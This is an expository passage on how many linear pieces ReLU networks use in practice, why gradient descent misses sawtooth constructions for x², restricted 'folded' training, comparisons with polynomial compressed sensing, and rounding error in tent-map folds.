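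By this rule, nine layers of three units start with about 27 pieces, while the folding construction has 512. Even 27 perfectly placed pieces cannot approximate x² with a uniform error below 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁶ for the construction. (The constant in the theorem can grow with the sum of the reciprocals of the widths, so the rule is less reliable for networks this narrow.)

Training changes the number of pieces very little. Hanin and Rolnick trained several networks for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The number of pieces fell slightly at first, then rose again, and always stayed within a small factor of its initial value.

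Recognising digits may not require many pieces, so in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) also tried tasks that do. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for up to thousands of random points in the plane. Their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training. The number of regions rose with the number of points, but only by a small factor, and training failed with the most points. Along a line, this architecture could have up to 33³ = 35,937 pieces, but typically has about 96.

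More recent work points the same way. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, counted the regions of small trained networks exactly and found that the number fell sharply as they added more randomly labelled points. In the hardest cases, the networks also failed to separate the classes. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* reports a slight rise before the point of failure, so the two studies disagree about moderately hard tasks, but neither found a network that used its capacity. One possible reason, proposed in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), is that training implicitly reduces the local density of regions, but how this happens has not yet been analysed in detail. These experiments all concern classification, so they are only indirect evidence about polynomials.

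### Why gradient descent misses the sawtooth

The sawtooth requires every layer to be nearly right at the same time. If the tent in every layer peaks at 3/4 instead of 1, nine layers produce 142 pieces instead of 512.

A small change in an early layer also affects every later layer. If the output of the first fold is off by η, the ninth sawtooth is off by up to 256η, so a change of 0.004 can turn a peak into a valley. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's sawtooth network, and most of its linear pieces disappeared.

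The sum for x² is less sensitive than the sawtooths themselves, because it divides the j-th one by 4ʲ. Suppose that fold j is off by η and the later folds are exact. Fold i is then off by up to 2^(i−j)η, and the error in the sum is at most

η(1/4ʲ + 2/4^(j+1) + 4/4^(j+2) + …) = 2η/4ʲ.

This is η/2 for the first fold and about 0.000008η for the ninth. The ninth layer's effect on the output is therefore up to 65,536 times weaker than the first's, and plain gradient descent barely changes its weights. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the steps for each weight separately, so it can move late layers as fast as early ones. But the ninth fold is a correction of size 4⁻⁹, which is only useful once the first fold is accurate to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Adam's steps are often around 0.001, so the early layers keep moving by more than this unless the steps shrink during training.

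Gradient descent also has no direct way to add pieces. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) shows a randomly initialised network whose first two layers add no breaks, because none of the weighted sums crosses zero on the domain. A very small change to the weights would not create a crossing, so the gradient contains no information about how to get one.

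### Building the folds into training

Milkert and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the weights. In layer j they replace the tent with a triangle whose peak is at an adjustable point aⱼ between 0 and 1. A network of depth L then has exactly 2ᴸ pieces for any choice of peaks. They first train only the peaks, then lift the restriction and train all the weights.

The output is again a weighted sum of the folded functions. If the limit of this sum for infinite depth is to have a continuous derivative, the scales sⱼ must satisfy

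sⱼ₊₁ = sⱼ(1 − aⱼ₊₁)aⱼ₊₂.

With every peak at 1/2, each scale is a quarter of the previous one, as in Yarotsky's sum.

They tested this on networks with five layers of four units, fitted to 500 evenly spaced points on [0,1], with 30 runs per method. The table gives the mean squared errors. For comparison, P ideally placed pieces approximate x³ with a mean squared error of about 0.0093/P⁴ and x¹¹ with about 0.0082/P⁴. The columns headed "pieces" give the P that would match the best run.

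| Method | x³, mean of runs | x³, best run | Pieces | x¹¹, best run | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 7.2 × 10⁻² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| Folded start, ordinary training | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| Peaks first, scales free | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 |
| Peaks first, scales tied to peaks | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 19 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 |

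The best of 30 randomly initialised networks, each with 20 units, did no better than five well-placed straight segments. The mean is much worse because about half of these networks collapsed. In a collapsed network, every unit in some layer outputs zero for all inputs, so the gradient vanishes and training stops.

The best restricted network has a root-mean-square error of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ on x³, about a sixteenth of the error from a random start and three times the minimum for 32 pieces. Training an unrestricted network from a folded start helps a lot for x³ but hardly at all for x¹¹.

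Milkert and colleagues prove that, with the scales tied to the peaks, the limiting function of a restricted network has a second derivative everywhere only if it is a parabola. This family therefore contains no cubic, so the last phase of training has to correct the remaining error. Huang and Zhang found a similar restriction for sums built from one repeated map.

Two such blocks side by side can represent functions that are not convex. On x³ − x over [−1,1], they reached an error of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 8 × 10⁻⁶ for an ordinary network of the same size. On (x² + y²)^(3/2), their error was 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the ordinary network. Two blocks can also represent a product, since xy is a difference of two squares.

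The advantage disappeared on tasks that do not need a precise curve. An image classifier with the blocks in its final layers was about as accurate on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) as one with ordinary layers. On a dataset of concrete strengths with eight inputs, the fully trained version did slightly worse than an ordinary network, with a test loss of 22.3 against 21.2.

Fokina and Oseledets instead trained the network one unit at a time. Each new unit applies ReLU to a weighted sum of all earlier units, with the weights chosen so that its output matches the remaining error as closely as possible. The method then recomputes all the output weights by least squares, which is easy to solve exactly. On x², this greedy method recovered the exponential decay of the error, while the best of 20 random starts with the same architecture did not. The search for each new unit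 becomes harder as the network grows, and Fokina and Oseledets had no specialised method for it.

### Smooth functions of several variables

The most extensive comparison with classical methods is by Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*. They used Adam to train fully connected ReLU networks of many shapes on up to about 1,000 samples of a known function, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They compared the networks with a method that fits a sum of about 3,000 Legendre polynomials to the same samples using compressed sensing, which favours solutions with few large coefficients.

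The networks rarely got beyond four correct digits, even for very smooth functions, while the polynomials reliably reached six or seven. For the function

exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64)

on [−1,1]⁸, the networks stopped at three digits and the polynomials reached nearly eight. Three digits is a weaker result than it sounds. This function only varies between about 0.88 and 0.93, so the best constant already has a relative error of about 0.006.

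The networks did better on a less smooth function of eight variables, where the polynomials had an error of about 0.02 and the best networks about a fifth of that. Both methods used the same samples, so lack of data alone cannot explain the gap on smooth functions.

Low training error did not guarantee low uniform error either. One network with 20 layers of 200 units reached a mean squared error of 5 × 10⁻⁷ on its samples but had a sharp spike between them, near x = 0.2334. The theorems in the earlier sections bound the largest error, but training only reduces the average error at the sample points.

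Adcock and Dexter also prove that the gap can be closed. They construct an architecture that approximates the polynomials and a training objective with which the trained network matches the guarantees for compressed sensing up to constants. This network would share the polynomials' weaknesses, for example on functions with jumps, which ordinary trained networks approximate at least roughly.

### Rounding error

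Rounding is another possible explanation for the poor results, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Each fold doubles any existing error, so after 53 folds an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the input would be about as large as the sawtooth's height.

This does not matter for the sum that gives x², because the sum divides the j-th sawtooth by 4ʲ. The slope of the sum never exceeds 2, so an input error of δ changes the output by at most 2δ.

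For example, double precision stores 0.3 with an error of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. After 20 folds the error has grown to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, but the sum then divides it by 4²⁰, which leaves about 10⁻²³.

The folds add no rounding error. Li (2018), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, shows that binary arithmetic computes the tent map exactly, because doubling a number only changes its exponent and the result of subtracting from 1 fits in the available digits. Each fold uses up one binary digit of the input, so in double precision the result reaches 0 after about 54 folds on average and stays there, although the true sawtooth keeps oscillating. This is a serious problem for long simulations of the tent map, but it does not affect the squaring network, since 26 folds already bring its error down to 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the 54th term would be smaller than 10⁻³².

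The only other source of error is the running total. Each of the 26 subtractions rounds a number between 0 and 1, with an error of at most 2⁻⁵⁴, so together they contribute less than 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the weights are not exactly 2 and −4, as after training, each fold adds a small error η. These errors add up to at most 2η/3, by the bound 2η/4ʲ above.

Rounding limits the accuracy of the finite-difference networks, which lose about half of the available digits. It also limits the accuracy of ReLU networks that sum monomials with very large coefficients, but the experiments in this section did not involve such sums.

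The training results fit this analysis. Adcock and Dexter trained some networks in both single and double precision. Double precision improved some of the results, but the networks still rarely got beyond four digits of accuracy, and on one function a 20-layer network became less accurate.

### Transformers trained on regression tasks

Trained transformers, by contrast, are often much smaller than the networks in the proofs and still do well. In the simulation by Ching and colleagues, 12 blocks were enough to beat a local polynomial fit.

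Hsu and colleagues trained transformers on random polynomials of degree 4, with coefficients drawn uniformly from [−1,1] in the Legendre basis. With 128 examples per prompt, their models had 16 heads, while their construction uses on the order of kn heads, which is 512 here if we ignore constants.

One likely reason for the difference is that these tasks need much less precision. With a few dozen noisy examples, the statistical error is far larger than 10⁻⁶, so the network does not need to compute a monomial to many digits.

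Training on several degrees at once can still require some care. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a schedule that starts with low-degree polynomials and moves to higher degrees. Its evaluation excludes the first k + 1 predictions for polynomials of degree k, because fewer than k + 1 examples do not determine the polynomial.
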